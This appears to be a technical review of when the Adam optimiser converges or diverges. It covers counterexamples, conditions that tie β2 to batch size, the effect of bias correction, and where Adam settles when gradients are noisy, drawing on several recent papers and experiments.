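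The number of steps in Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin's guarantee grows like 1/ε² and does not depend on d. With σ = 1, a target gradient norm of 0.1 and a failure probability of one third, their formula requires more than 10²⁰ steps at ε = 10⁻⁸, even if its unspecified numerical constants take the favourable value of 1. They argue that ε, unlike d, is a setting one can change, and report that raising it from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01 made little difference to the test error of three networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. This defence is reasonable, but the formula still requires several hundred million steps at ε = 0.01, and a larger ε makes Adam behave more like SGD.

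The ℓ1 bound of Li, Dong and Lin is much better. For the GPT-2 run, if the gradient's ℓ1 norm is close to √d times its Euclidean norm, the bound corresponds to a Euclidean norm of about 0.54(σ²LΔ)^(1/4) + 0.13√(LΔ). Whether that is small depends mostly on L, which is hard to measure for a whole network. The theorem also requires a learning rate of γ = √(Δ/(4TdL)), which for this run is about 6 · 10⁻⁷/√L if Δ is 8. Unless L is tiny, this is far below the 0.001 that Kingma and Ba suggest. Li, Dong and Lin call their settings for the learning rate and the two decay factors "unpractical", and leave the analysis of constant decay factors such as 0.9 and 0.999 to future work.

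## When does Adam diverge, and how does batch size enter?

Most of the proofs above require β2 to be close to 1, and many require it to be closer for longer runs. Part of this requirement is unavoidable. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a one-parameter loss on which Adam with a small β2 converges to the worst allowed value of the parameter. How much this matters for training depends on whether one chooses β2 before or after fixing the problem, and on the number of mini-batches in the dataset.

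### Rare large gradients

The parameter x ranges from −1 to 1, and Adam moves it back to the nearest endpoint whenever a step leaves this interval. Adam cycles through three training examples, one at a time, with losses Cx, −x and −x in that order. For C > 2, the average loss, (C − 2)x/3, is lowest at x = −1. Reddi and colleagues set β1 = 0 and β2 = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 for C = 3. The table shows the first six steps with a constant learning rate γ, without bias correction and away from the endpoints.

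| Step | Gradient | v | Adam's step | Adam's total movement | SGD's total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.10 | −1.05γ | −1.05γ | −3γ |
| 2 | −1 | 1.71 | +0.76γ | −0.29γ | −2γ |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97γ | +0.68γ | −1γ |
| 4 | 3 | 8.21 | −1.05γ | −0.37γ | −4γ |
| 5 | −1 | 1.72 | +0.76γ | +0.39γ | −3γ |
| 6 | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97γ | +1.36γ | −2γ |

In SGD, the one large gradient outweighs the two small ones. In Adam, v jumps as soon as the large gradient arrives, so that gradient is divided by about 2.9. One step later v has lost most of the jump, so Adam divides the small gradients by only 1.3 and 1.04. Every three steps therefore move x up by about 0.68γ, until it reaches 1, where the loss is highest. A learning rate that shrinks like 1/√n slows the drift but does not reverse it.

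The example also shows the flaw in Kingma and Ba's regret proof, which assumed that γ_n/√v_n never increases. In the example, this ratio more than doubles between steps 1 and 2. Reddi and colleagues propose a variant, AMSGrad, that prevents such increases by dividing by the square root of the largest v so far. They prove that its average regret tends to zero on convex losses if β1 decreases during the run.

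A larger β2 also fixes this example. For C = 3 and small learning rates, the drift reverses at β2 ≈ 0.47, because v then decays slowly enough after the large gradient to shrink the small steps too. But Reddi and colleagues simulated a harder problem of the same kind, with a gradient of 1010 at one step in every 101 and −10 at the others. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, x again went to the wrong end. On that problem the drift reverses only at β2 ≈ 0.9995, so even the usual 0.999 would fail. Drawing the gradients at random instead of in a fixed order did not help either.

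### Which comes first, the problem or β2?

The general theorem of Reddi and colleagues covers every fixed pair with β1 < √β2, which includes all the usual settings. For each pair, they construct a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not tend to zero. The problem has a gradient of C at one step in every C and −1 at the others, and C depends on β1 and β2. One of their conditions on C is

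β2^((C−2)/2) · C² ≤ 1.

The proof requires C to be about 480 for β2 = 0.95 and about 42,600 for β2 = 0.999. Adam can fail without values this large, as the simulation with a ratio of 101 shows. Still, the problem has to change as β2 approaches 1.

Zhang and colleagues point out that practitioners choose in the opposite order, tuning β1 and β2 after the dataset and batch size are set. Order matters for gradient descent too. Any fixed learning rate γ diverges on a steep enough quadratic, but once an L-smooth loss is given, any γ below 2/L is safe. Reddi and colleagues had already concluded that Adam's settings must be "problem-dependent", but they expected this to mean separate values of ε, β1 and β2 for each parameter in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single pair of β1 and β2 for all parameters is enough.

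### Convergence above a threshold

Let K be the number of mini-batches in the dataset, F_i the average loss on the i-th of them, and F the average of the F_i. For a dataset of fixed size, doubling the batch size M halves K. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Every F_i is smooth with the same constant L, and F has a lower bound.
- There are constants D1 and D0 such that, at every θ, ‖∇F_1(θ)‖² + … + ‖∇F_K(θ)‖² ≤ D1‖∇F(θ)‖² + D0.

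The second assumption lets the noise grow with the gradient. When D1 = K, it becomes the more common assumption of bounded variance, which Zhang and colleagues show is false even for least squares, unless all the data vectors are parallel. They also don't assume bounded gradients, because that would rule out the kind of divergence they want to study.

Suppose that mini-batches are independent uniform draws, that the learning rate at step k is γ_1/√k, and that

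β1 < √β2 and β2 ≥ 1 − c(1 − β1^K)/K⁵,

where c ≤ 1 depends on the problem class but not on K, β1 or T. Then for all sufficiently large T, if D0 and D1 are positive,

min over k ≤ T of E[min{ ‖∇F(θ_k)‖²/√D0, ‖∇F(θ_k)‖/(2√(dD1)) }] = O( log T / ((1 − β2)√T) ) + O( (1 − β2)√D0 ).

The last line of the proof has (1 − β2)² in the first denominator, so the exact dependence on β2 is less certain than the theorem's statement suggests. The theorem for sampling without replacement has the same form, with K^5.5 in place of K⁵.

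If D0 = 0, every mini-batch gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is zero. The second error term then disappears, and the smallest expected gradient norm tends to zero. The condition D0 = 0 is plausible for a network large enough to fit every training example, but much less so for a language model trained on text that no model can predict perfectly.

If D0 > 0, the theorem guarantees only that Adam reaches a neighbourhood of the critical points. Near a critical point the squared term is the smaller of the two, so the remaining gradient norm is of order √((1 − β2)D0). Halving it requires dividing 1 − β2 by four, which also increases the first error term and requires a longer run. Adam itself has this limitation, as Zhang and colleagues showed by running it with a learning rate of 0.1/√k on a convex quadratic built from one loss (x − 10)² and nine losses −0.1(x − 100/9)². The gradient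 never reached zero, though it came closer for larger β2. At the minimiser x = 0, the first loss has a gradient of −20 and the other nine each have a gradient of about +2.2. Adam treats these two gradients unequally, which produces an offset.

The proof shows why memory matters. Its main lemma establishes that 1/√v is usually close to 1/√ṽ, where ṽ is the substitute for v introduced above. If v averages over many passes through the data, it contains many gradients from each mini-batch, and one more draw hardly changes it. The lemma's bound on the probability of failure is

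K · exp(−1/(160(1 − β2)K)).

This is small only if the memory of v, about 1/(1 − β2) steps, is much longer than the K steps of one pass. To handle momentum, the proof uses a K-step version of the shifted sequence z_n, defined as (θ_n − β1^K θ_{n−K})/(1 − β1^K), in which gradients from more than K steps ago nearly cancel.

The theorem's threshold is much stricter than this lemma alone suggests. Even with c = 1, the usual β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 satisfy it only if the dataset consists of at most three mini-batches. For MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and a batch size of 1, it requires 1 − β2 to be below about 10⁻²⁴. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that either the power K⁵ or the factor of order d⁴K^4.5 hidden in the log T/√T term is tight. So the theorem establishes that a safe β2 exists for each class of problems, but gives no usable value for it.

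### Divergence to infinity

To show that a small β2 can make Adam diverge, Zhang and colleagues replace the linear losses with quadratics and no longer restrict x to an interval. One mini-batch has the loss Kx²/2, and each of the other K − 1 has the loss −x²/2. The average loss is x²/(2K), which has its minimum at 0.

When β1 = β2 = 0, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient. If x starts positive and the K mini-batches are taken in order, the first moves x down by the learning rate γ and each of the others moves it up by γ, so one pass adds (K − 2)γ. If K ≥ 3 and γ is proportional to 1/√k in the k-th pass, these increases add up to infinity. The parameter, the loss and the gradient then all grow without limit, provided that the first learning rate is too small for x to jump across the minimum.

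Adam also diverges throughout a region of pairs (β1, β2), which Zhang and colleagues describe by two explicit inequalities. Without momentum, the inequalities hold up to β2 ≈ 0.40 for K = 10 and up to β2 ≈ 0.80 for K = 50. The convergence theorem covers no β2 below 1 − 3·10⁻⁹ for K = 50. At least one boundary between convergence and divergence must lie in this gap, but its shape and position are unknown.

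The divergence theorem covers every class with K ≥ 3 and D1 ≥ 19K²/8. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, gives the lower bound on D1 as 2K² instead. The theorem's written proof covers only the function above, for which D1 is K⁴ + K³ − K², with a fixed cyclic order. Zhang and colleagues state that the other cases follow in the same way.

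Their inequalities do not support their further claim that the region grows to fill the whole square of possible β1 and β2 as K increases. Whatever K is, the first inequality can hold only if β1 < √(1 − β2), so for β1 = 0.9 it requires β2 < 0.19. The proof therefore does not establish divergence for the usual pairs, 0.9 with 0.95 or 0.999, at any K. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, noticed the restriction in an earlier version of the proof. They sketch a repair for the case where β1 and β2 are fixed before the problem is chosen, in which the first two thirds of the mini-batches have the loss −x² and the rest have 16x². If K is large enough, the gradients from each block have little effect on Adam's updates soon after the next block begins, and Adam takes almost full-sized steps in the wrong direction for two thirds of every pass.

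### Batch size in experiments

Averaging over a batch makes rare large gradients smaller and more frequent. If the examples with slopes 3, −1 and −1 are instead drawn independently at random, the gradient for M = 1 has the correct, positive sign with probability 1/3, so an optimiser that uses only signs drifts the wrong way. With M = 2, the probability rises to 5/9, and the optimiser drifts the right way. With all three examples in every batch, the gradient is always 1/3.

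To look for such an effect in real training, Zhang and colleagues ran Adam with 2,500 settings on each of two image datasets, varying β1 and β2 from 0 to 0.98 in steps of 0.02. On MNIST, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 units for 20 passes, with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell tenfold after 30, 60 and 90 passes. On both datasets, a large β2 gave a low training loss for almost every β1, and the loss was about 1.4 times as high when β1 and β2 were both small. With larger batches, the transition from high to low loss occurred at a smaller β2.

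The direction agrees with the theory, but the loss was 1.4 times as high and did not diverge to infinity. The grid also included good results at β2 = 0.98 or below, far from the threshold in the theorem. These runs are better evidence for a gradual increase in loss as memory shortens than for the sharp boundary that Zhang and colleagues prove exists in the worst case.

Evidence from language models is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues reproduce another group's results on the best β2 at each batch size for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They also quote a rule that Marek and colleagues proposed in 2025, which replaces β2 with β2^(B2/B1) when the batch size changes from B1 to B2. This keeps the memory of v constant when measured in training examples rather than steps. The right-hand column below shows the values this rule gives, starting from β2 = 0.95 at a batch size of 2,048.

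| Batch size | Best β2 found | β2 from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 256 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.987 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.975 |
| 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 16,384 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The rule is close to the best values found for smaller batches, but not for very large ones. Halving the batch size roughly halves 1 − β2 under the rule, but divides it by 32 in the theorem's threshold when c is fixed and K is large.

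Porian and colleagues likewise reported in 2024 that raising β2 from 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.999 is essential for small batches. Two groups found that language-model training fails when β1 and β2 are both near 0 and improves greatly when both are 0.95 or 0.975. But Zhang and colleagues cite language-model runs in which a β2 of 0.999 did worse than 0.95, and they recommend raising β2 only when Adam is not working well, especially with small batches.

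### Non-convergence for every β1 and β2

The theorem of Reddi and colleagues left open whether Adam can also fail when β1 ≥ √β2, and whether bounded gradients would prevent the failure, since the gradients in its examples grow without limit as β2 approaches 1. Heilman and Mohanty settle both questions in a paper from July 2026. For every β1 and β2 in [0, 1) and every ε ≥ 0, they construct convex losses on [−1, 1], with slopes between 1 and 3 in absolute value, on which Adam's average regret stays above zero. The learning rate may be any positive sequence that tends to zero, has an infinite sum, and changes by a factor that tends to 1 from one step to the next.

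The losses cycle through slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, with a small δ > 0. The proof begins with δ = 0, where the slopes sum to zero. Because the gradients do not depend on x, the momentum and the second moment v each settle into a cycle of three values. The momentum values also sum to zero, with one positive and two negative. The positive value, which decreases x, coincides with the largest v, so Adam divides it by more than the other two. Each cycle therefore increases x, for any β1, β2 and ε. By continuity, this still holds for sufficiently small δ > 0, although the average loss is then lowest at x = −1. Adam converges to x = 1, and the average regret tends to 2δ/3.

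The result also holds for Adam with bias correction, for random draws of the three slopes, and for several other optimisers, including AdamW and Muon. For AdamW, Heilman and Mohanty move the interval to [−4, −2], where weight decay also pulls the parameter towards the wrong end.

The example does less harm the smaller δ has to be. If ε is negligible and β1 = 0.9, the formulas for the settled averages give an upper limit on δ of about 0.0027 for β2 = 0.95 and about 0.00005 for β2 = 0.999. With β2 = 0.999 and gradients of size 1 and 2, the average regret is at most 0.000035. So at the usual settings, Adam fails on this family of problems only when the large and small gradients cancel almost exactly, and its regret is then very small. The simulation by Reddi and colleagues shows that Adam can fail without such close cancellation when the large gradients are rarer and larger.

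Heilman and Mohanty do not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because they choose δ after β1 and β2. If δ is fixed first, say at 0.001, Adam with β1 = 0.9 moves in the wrong direction for β2 = 0.95 and in the right direction for β2 = 0.999. In the second assumption above, the full gradient is δ/3 and the squared gradients add up to about 6, so D1 must be about 54/δ² when D0 = 0. Reddi and colleagues make their problem harder by increasing the number of mini-batches, whereas Heilman and Mohanty keep K = 3 and increase D1. Both changes raise the β2 that Adam needs. Heilman and Mohanty's theorem also concerns regret for linear losses on a bounded interval, while Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem concerns gradients on the whole space for losses with a lower bound. Heilman and Mohanty call their theorem "incomparable" with the divergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

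Larger batches do not always prevent Adam from diverging. Heilman and Mohanty cite examples by Wang and Klabjan in which Adam diverges on strongly convex losses even with large mini-batches. They also cite a one-parameter example by Toint in which Adam with a constant learning rate can diverge on a smooth loss without gradient noise, whatever Adam's other hyperparameters are. The convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem in Toint's example because it uses a shrinking learning rate.

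## What does bias correction change in the proofs and in training?

Heilman and Mohanty's counterexamples work with and without bias correction, and most convergence proofs leave the correction out, which suggests that it matters little in the long run. Early in a run, though, it can change Adam's step length severalfold, and with β2 = 0.999 this early period lasts a thousand steps or more.

### A multiplier on the learning rate

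Suppose a parameter has the same gradient g at every step. The weights in the two running averages add up to 1 − β1^n and 1 − β2^n, so m_n = (1 − β1^n) · g and v_n = (1 − β2^n) · g². Dividing by these factors gives back g and g². If the gradients are noisy but their mean and mean square stay fixed, the division gives back those two values in expectation, and Kingma and Ba justified the correction this way. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, object that the mean does not usually stay fixed at the start of training, because the first steps change the expected gradient considerably unless the learning rate rises very gradually.

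Inserting the corrected averages into the update gives

m̂_n / (√v̂_n + ε) = q_n · m_n / (√v_n + ε√(1 − β2^n)), with q_n = √(1 − β2^n) / (1 − β1^n).

So apart from a smaller ε, bias correction just multiplies the learning rate by q_n:

| Step n | β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 | β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 | β1 = β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
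| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With β2 = 0.999, the correction shortens the early steps. Laing and Orvieto describe this as a very gradual warm-up, although q_n first falls to 0.152 at step 12 and then rises, reaching 0.9 at about step 1,660. With β2 = 0.95, the correction lengthens the first few steps.

The corrected first step is always γ, as the worked example at the start showed, so the value 2.24 does not mean that this step is too long. The uncorrected first step depends on the settings and is 3.2γ, 0.45γ and 0.22γ in the three columns. With a constant gradient, corrected Adam moves by γ at every step, while uncorrected Adam with β2 = 0.999 moves by up to 6.6γ per step and covers about twice the distance in the first 1,000 steps.

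### When a proof can ignore it

The numerator of q_n lies between √(1 − β2) and 1, and the denominator between 1 − β1 and 1, so q_n lies between √(1 − β2) and 1/(1 − β1). It tends to 1 as n grows. For fixed β1 and β2, these bounds affect the constants in a convergence theorem but not the rate, which is why Zhang and colleagues leave the correction out of their main proof.

The argument fails if β2 depends on the length of the run, as in several of the theorems above, which set β2 = 1 − 1/T. Then q_n is still only about 0.80 at the last step, so the start-up phase lasts as long as the run. The lower bound √(1 − β2) becomes 1/√T instead of a constant, and a proof that used it would lose a 1/√T convergence rate. Défossez and colleagues avoid this because they drop only the correction of m, whose effect ends after a few dozen steps. The remaining factor √(1 − β2^n) never decreases, which also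 simplifies their analysis.

Short runs are a problem even when β2 is fixed, and a theorem that holds only for "sufficiently large T" does not help with them. Nayak, White and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Stochastic Update Bias in Preconditioned Language Model Optimizers*, fine-tune a language model for 62 steps with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. Given the same gradients, Adam without bias correction would take steps 3 to 7 times as long throughout such a run.

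### Proofs that keep the correction

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues restore bias correction by replacing γ_n with q_n·γ_n. Their proof bounds q_n above by 1/(1 − β1) and below by √(1 − β2), which are 10 and 0.032 at the usual settings. But q_n stays between 0.15 and 1 at those settings, so the resulting constants are much worse than they need to be. Treating the first few thousand steps separately would probably avoid most of this problem.

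Liu's proof for nonsmooth losses includes bias correction, unlike earlier proofs of its kind. These proofs treat training as a repeated game in which the algorithm chooses a step and then incurs a loss that depends on the next gradient. Adam's steps match those of follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard strategy for such games. The usual bound on this strategy's total loss requires that its internal step sizes never increase, but they include a factor q_n that increases for most of a run with β2 = 0.999. Liu shows that q_n grows by at most a factor of √β2/β1 per step, about 1.11 at the usual settings, and that the other factors shrink at least as fast, so the step sizes never increase.

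The same analysis gives a limit on how far Adam can move a parameter at step n, leaving aside the random multiplier in Liu's learning rate:

γ · q_n · (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) · √((1 − r^(2n))/(1 − r²)), with r = β1/√β2.

For β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, this limit is γ at step 1, 1.04γ at step 10, 2.2γ at step 100 and 5.8γ at step 1,000, and it approaches the ceiling of 7.3γ derived earlier. Without the correction, the limit is already 3.2γ at step 1 and 6.8γ at step 10. So at these settings, bias correction protects against very long early steps. The final theorem does not reflect this protection because the proof replaces the rising limit with its largest value.

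Liu's choice of β1 and β2 also keeps the start-up phase short. Both have 1 − β of order T^(−8/13), so in a run of 50,000 steps the moving averages cover roughly the last 800 steps, and the start-up phase takes up a smaller share of the run as T grows.

Zhu and Huang use the correction of the momentum more directly. Corrected momentum satisfies

m̂_n = p_n · g_n + (1 − p_n) · m̂_{n−1}, with p_n = (1 − β1)/(1 − β1^n).

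The weight p_n falls from 1 at the first step towards 1 − β1. If we write g_n as the true gradient plus noise, m̂_n splits into two parts. The first part, p_n·∇F(θ_{n−1}) plus the old momentum term, is fixed before the algorithm draws the new batch. The second is p_n times the current noise, which has mean zero given the past. For noise with Gaussian-like tails, standard inequalities for sums of such noise terms then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest squared gradient norm in a single run is at most of order 1/√T + log(1/δ)/T.

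This proof requires the predictable part to differ from the true gradient by at most κ‖∇F‖ at every step. It needs κ ≤ b/(4B), where b and B are again the bounds on Adam's denominators, so κ can never be more than 1/4. Bias correction matters here because without it, the predictable part of the first step would be 0.1·∇F, an error of 90%, and even with a constant gradient the error would stay above 25% until step 14.

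The assumption is also very strong. For b = 10⁻⁸ and B = 1, κ can be at most 2.5 · 10⁻⁹. Near a critical point the true gradient is tiny but the noise in the old momentum is not, so ordinary mini-batch training would violate the assumption. Zhu and Huang acknowledge that it does not follow from their noise assumptions. Their theorem shows how to handle corrected momentum but establishes little about Adam as people use it.

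### Training without it

To test whether the correction helps in practice, Laing and Orvieto trained a language model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers on 2.5 billion tokens of the SlimPajama dataset. They used AdamW with gradient clipping and a batch size of 256, tried a range of learning rates, and averaged over three random seeds. One set of runs had a constant learning rate. In the other, the learning rate rose linearly over the first 10% of steps, then fell to zero along a cosine curve. They compared perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

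| β1, β2 | Learning rate | Effect of removing bias correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.999 | warm-up and decay | same best perplexity, but more sensitive to the learning rate |
| 0.95, 0.95 | warm-up and decay | none |
| 0.9, 0.999 | constant | worse |
| 0.95, 0.95 | constant | slightly better |

A warm-up makes the correction largely redundant. For β1 = β2 = 0.95, q_n is large only while the scheduled learning rate is close to zero. For β2 = 0.999, q_n also lowers the peak, so the corrected learning rate is still 20% below its nominal value after a warm-up of 1,000 steps. Tuning the learning rate makes up for this, which explains why the best perplexity is the same.

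The last row is more surprising. Laing and Orvieto suggest that the high initial q_n destabilises training. This makes sense if noise dominates the gradients, even though the corrected first step is only γ. With pure noise and β1 = β2 = 0.95, the typical corrected step starts at γ and shrinks to about 0.16γ once momentum averages over many batches. Without the correction, it shrinks only from 0.22γ to 0.16γ. The correction therefore mainly lengthens the earliest steps, which are based on the least data.

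A further test with β1 = β2 set to 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and 0.9875 fits this explanation. With a constant learning rate, the corrected version was always worse, and the gap grew with β. The two versions showed no visible difference with warm-up and decay. These runs used one seed each. Removing the correction made no clear difference under either schedule in image classification, with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet.

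Laing and Orvieto's evidence supports the claim that someone who uses a warm-up and tunes the learning rate can do without bias correction, which is narrower than their conclusion that both software and theory should drop it. They tested one size of language model and no short fine-tuning runs, where the correction never has time to fade. They also did not test the common language-model setting of β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, though a large effect there would be surprising because q_n stays between 0.91 and 1.17 from the fifth step on. For the default β2 of 0.999, it seems worth keeping the correction because it adds almost no computation and makes training less sensitive to the choice of learning rate.

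### The error that remains

Bias correction compensates for starting both averages at zero. It does not remove a second kind of bias discussed in this literature, which is the difference between Adam's expected update and the update that exact gradients and exact second moments would give. This second bias lasts for the whole run because Adam divides one noisy quantity by another.

Nayak and colleagues separate two causes. The first is that the numerator and denominator are computed from the same batch, so their errors are correlated. The second is that the inverse of an unbiased denominator is still biased. For example, if the denominator is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, its mean is 1, but the mean of its inverse is 4/3. For a denominator with mean p and variance s², the inverse is too large by about s²/p³ on average. In this example, that approximation gives 0.25, while the actual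 excess is 0.33.

To fix the first problem, they compute the numerator and the denominator from different examples. To fix the second, they estimate s²/p³ from the variation within the batch and subtract it. Splitting the batch in half made AdamW substantially worse at the same learning rate. Half a batch gives a noisier gradient, whose square is larger on average, so the steps became too short. They therefore split each batch of 512 sequences into 64 groups of 8, divided each group's gradient by a denominator based on the other 504 sequences, and averaged the 64 results. The embedding parameters kept the standard AdamW update.

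They tested this by training a half-billion-parameter model with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture from scratch for 500 steps. The held-out loss was 4.687, compared with 4.836 for standard AdamW. When they corrupted 20% of the training sequences, the improvement was only 0.019.

The larger gain is hard to attribute to the correction because each result comes from a single seed, and the corrected run used a learning rate of 0.0009 for most parameters, compared with 0.0006 for the standard run. The formula for the grouped version also seems to understate s² because it uses the variance among the 64 denominators, which share nearly all their data and so hardly differ. The standard jackknife estimate for such overlapping samples would be about 62 times as large. If the code follows the formula, this run tests the separation of numerator and denominator but barely tests the correction of the inverse.

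In fine-tuning, the best loss was 1.347 for standard AdamW and 1.346 for the corrected version, which needed a learning rate five times as high to reach it. At the same learning rate, the corrected version did slightly worse. This is what one would expect if the correction mainly shortened the steps.

Separating the batches makes the average update at fixed parameters equal to the true gradient with each entry multiplied by a positive number, so the average update is zero exactly where the gradient is zero. But it also removes a safeguard, since an unusually large gradient no longer increases its own denominator. Nayak and colleagues prove convergence for updates whose average error is at most a fixed fraction of the gradient. Standard Adam violates this condition in the earlier example with one steep loss and nine shallow ones, because its average update at the minimiser is not zero.

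## Where do the parameters settle when the gradients are noisy?

When the gradients are noisy, Adam's average update at a minimiser is usually not zero, so Adam tends to move away from the minimiser even when the learning rate shrinks to zero. If the parameters settle, they settle where the average update is zero, which is generally a different point.

### Following signs

For a single parameter θ with loss (θ − X)², where X is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, the average loss is (θ − 0.2)² + 0.16. The minimiser is the mean of the data, 0.2, and SGD converges to it with a suitable shrinking learning rate.

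With batch size 1 and β1 = β2 = ε = 0, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient. For any θ between 0 and 1, the gradient 2(θ − X) is positive when X = 0 and negative when X = 1. Adam therefore moves θ down by γ with probability 0.8 and up by γ with probability 0.2, an average step of −0.6γ. Below 0, every gradient is negative, so every step goes up. As a result, θ drifts to 0, the median of the data, where the average loss is 0.2, rather than to 0.2, the mean, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.16. Between 0 and 0.2, Adam on average moves in the opposite direction to gradient descent. In effect, it minimises the average of |θ − X|, whose derivative is the sign of θ − X.

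The theorems below do not cover this example because they require ε > 0 and β1² < β2. At the usual settings, the same mechanism is much weaker but still present.

### The Adam vector field

Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, describe Adam's average motion with a function that they call the Adam vector field. Fix the parameters at θ, and let g_0, g_1, g_2, … be independent mini-batch gradients at that θ, with g_0 the most recent. For each parameter i, the field is

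f_i(θ) = −E[ (1 − β1) · Σ β1^k · g_{k,i} / ( √((1 − β2) · Σ β2^k · g_{k,i}²) + ε ) ],

where both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. In words, f(θ) is the average update, per unit of learning rate, that Adam would make if θ stayed fixed for so long that the two running averages no longer depended on how they started. The field depends on β1, β2 and ε, and through the mini-batch gradients it also depends on the batch size M.

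When the learning rate is small, θ changes slowly compared with the running averages, so Adam should roughly follow the differential equation dΨ/dt = f(Ψ). Time is the sum of the learning rates so far, t_n = γ_1 + … + γ_n. In the sign-following example, f = −0.6 between 0 and 1, so θ takes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 units of time to move from 1 to 0, or about 1,670 steps at γ = 0.001.

Dereich and Jentzen prove that the typical distance between θ_n and a solution of this equation is at most a constant times √γ_n, once the effect of the starting point is negligible. They assume that the field draws nearby points towards the solution, and the bound applies only until the run leaves the region where this holds. A solution that starts at a zero of the field stays there, so the theorem also bounds Adam's distance from such a zero.

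The proof divides the run into windows. Within each window it computes all gradients at the parameters from the window's start, and it replaces older gradients with fresh draws at those same parameters. Apart from bias correction, the expected update in this simplified process is exactly f. The rest of the proof bounds the effect of the replacements. Changing a gradient from k steps ago by some amount changes the current update by at most that amount times

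((1 − β1)/ε) · (β1^k + β2^(k/2) / √(1 − β1²/β2)).

The argument uses the condition β1² < β2 here. For β2 = 0.999, the second term halves about every 1,400 steps, so old gradients lose their influence slowly. The bound is also very loose at ε = 10⁻⁸ because it contains the factor 1/ε.

### Why a limit must be a zero of the field

If the learning rates have an infinite sum, Adam can converge only to a point where f is zero. Suppose it converged to a point where f is not zero. Late in the run, take a stretch of steps whose learning rates add up to a small number r. The parameters hardly change during the stretch, but each learning rate is tiny, so the stretch contains enough steps for the noise to average out. The parameters therefore move by about r · f in total. Because the learning rates have an infinite sum, such stretches keep occurring, each with about the same movement, which contradicts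 convergence.

Dereich and colleagues state the result in a general form. If Adam converges in probability to a limit, possibly a random one, then the limit is a zero of the Adam vector field with probability 1. The assumptions are mild:

- The loss is twice continuously differentiable, with derivatives that grow at most polynomially.
- The data are independent draws with finite moments of every order.
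- The learning rates shrink to zero without dropping abruptly, and their sum is infinite.

The theorem does not require the loss to be convex, so it also covers many networks with smooth activation functions. It does not establish that Adam converges, or that every zero of the field attracts Adam.

### An average of ratios

With exact gradients, a zero of the field is a critical point, and vice versa. If G is the partial derivative of F with respect to a parameter, the numerator settles at G and the denominator at |G| + ε, so the field is −G/(|G| + ε). The field also vanishes wherever every mini-batch gradient does, which can happen when a network fits all its training examples.

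With noise that persists at the minimiser, the two usually differ. In the example above, the gradient at θ = 0.2 is −1.6 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 with probability 0.8. These average to zero, and their mean square is 0.64. Let β1 = 0 and suppose that earlier gradients have brought v to 0.64. The next step then has the following averages:

| β2 | √v if the gradient is −1.6 | √v if it is 0.4 | Average pull up | Average pull down | Average step |
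|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2γ | 0.8γ | −0.6γ |
| 0.95 | 0.858 | 0.785 | 0.373γ | 0.408γ | −0.035γ |
| 0.999 | 0.8012 | 0.7997 | 0.39940γ | 0.40015γ | −0.00075γ |

As in the example of Reddi and colleagues, the rare large gradient loses some of its influence, so Adam moves towards the more common data value. Momentum does not correct this, because the older gradients it adds to the numerator when β1 > 0 also contribute to v, so each adds an error in the same direction.

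The error would vanish if one divided the average numerator by the average denominator instead of averaging the ratio. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) analyses an idealised Adam of this kind, in which m moves towards the true gradient and v towards the expected squared gradient. At any resting point of that system, m = ∇F = 0, so the point is a critical point of the loss. The idealisation is reasonable when 1 − β1 and 1 − β2 shrink with the learning rate, because both running averages then cover more and more steps. With fixed β1 and β2, v keeps fluctuating however small the learning rate becomes.

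### The Adam symmetry theorem

How often does Adam miss the minimiser? For one simple class of problems there is an exact answer, which Dereich, Do, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger first posted in November 2025 and revised in June 2026. The setting is as follows:

- The loss on a data point x is ‖θ − x‖², so the minimiser is the mean of the data.
- The data are independent draws that take at most two values, v and w, which may be vectors.
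- Adam uses both bias corrections, with fixed ε > 0, 0 < β1 < 1 and β1² < β2 < 1.
- The learning rate tends to zero, but not too fast. For example, γ_n = n^(−r) works for 0 < r < 1.

The theorem is that Adam converges in probability to the minimiser for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric about some point. For symmetric data, the typical distance to the minimiser after n steps is also at most √γ_n times a constant that does not depend on the batch size.

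Two-valued data are symmetric only if both values are equally likely or there is no randomness. Even a split of 50.01% to 49.99% breaks the symmetry. However, the theorem concerns exact convergence, and with such a small imbalance Adam may still settle very close to the minimiser.

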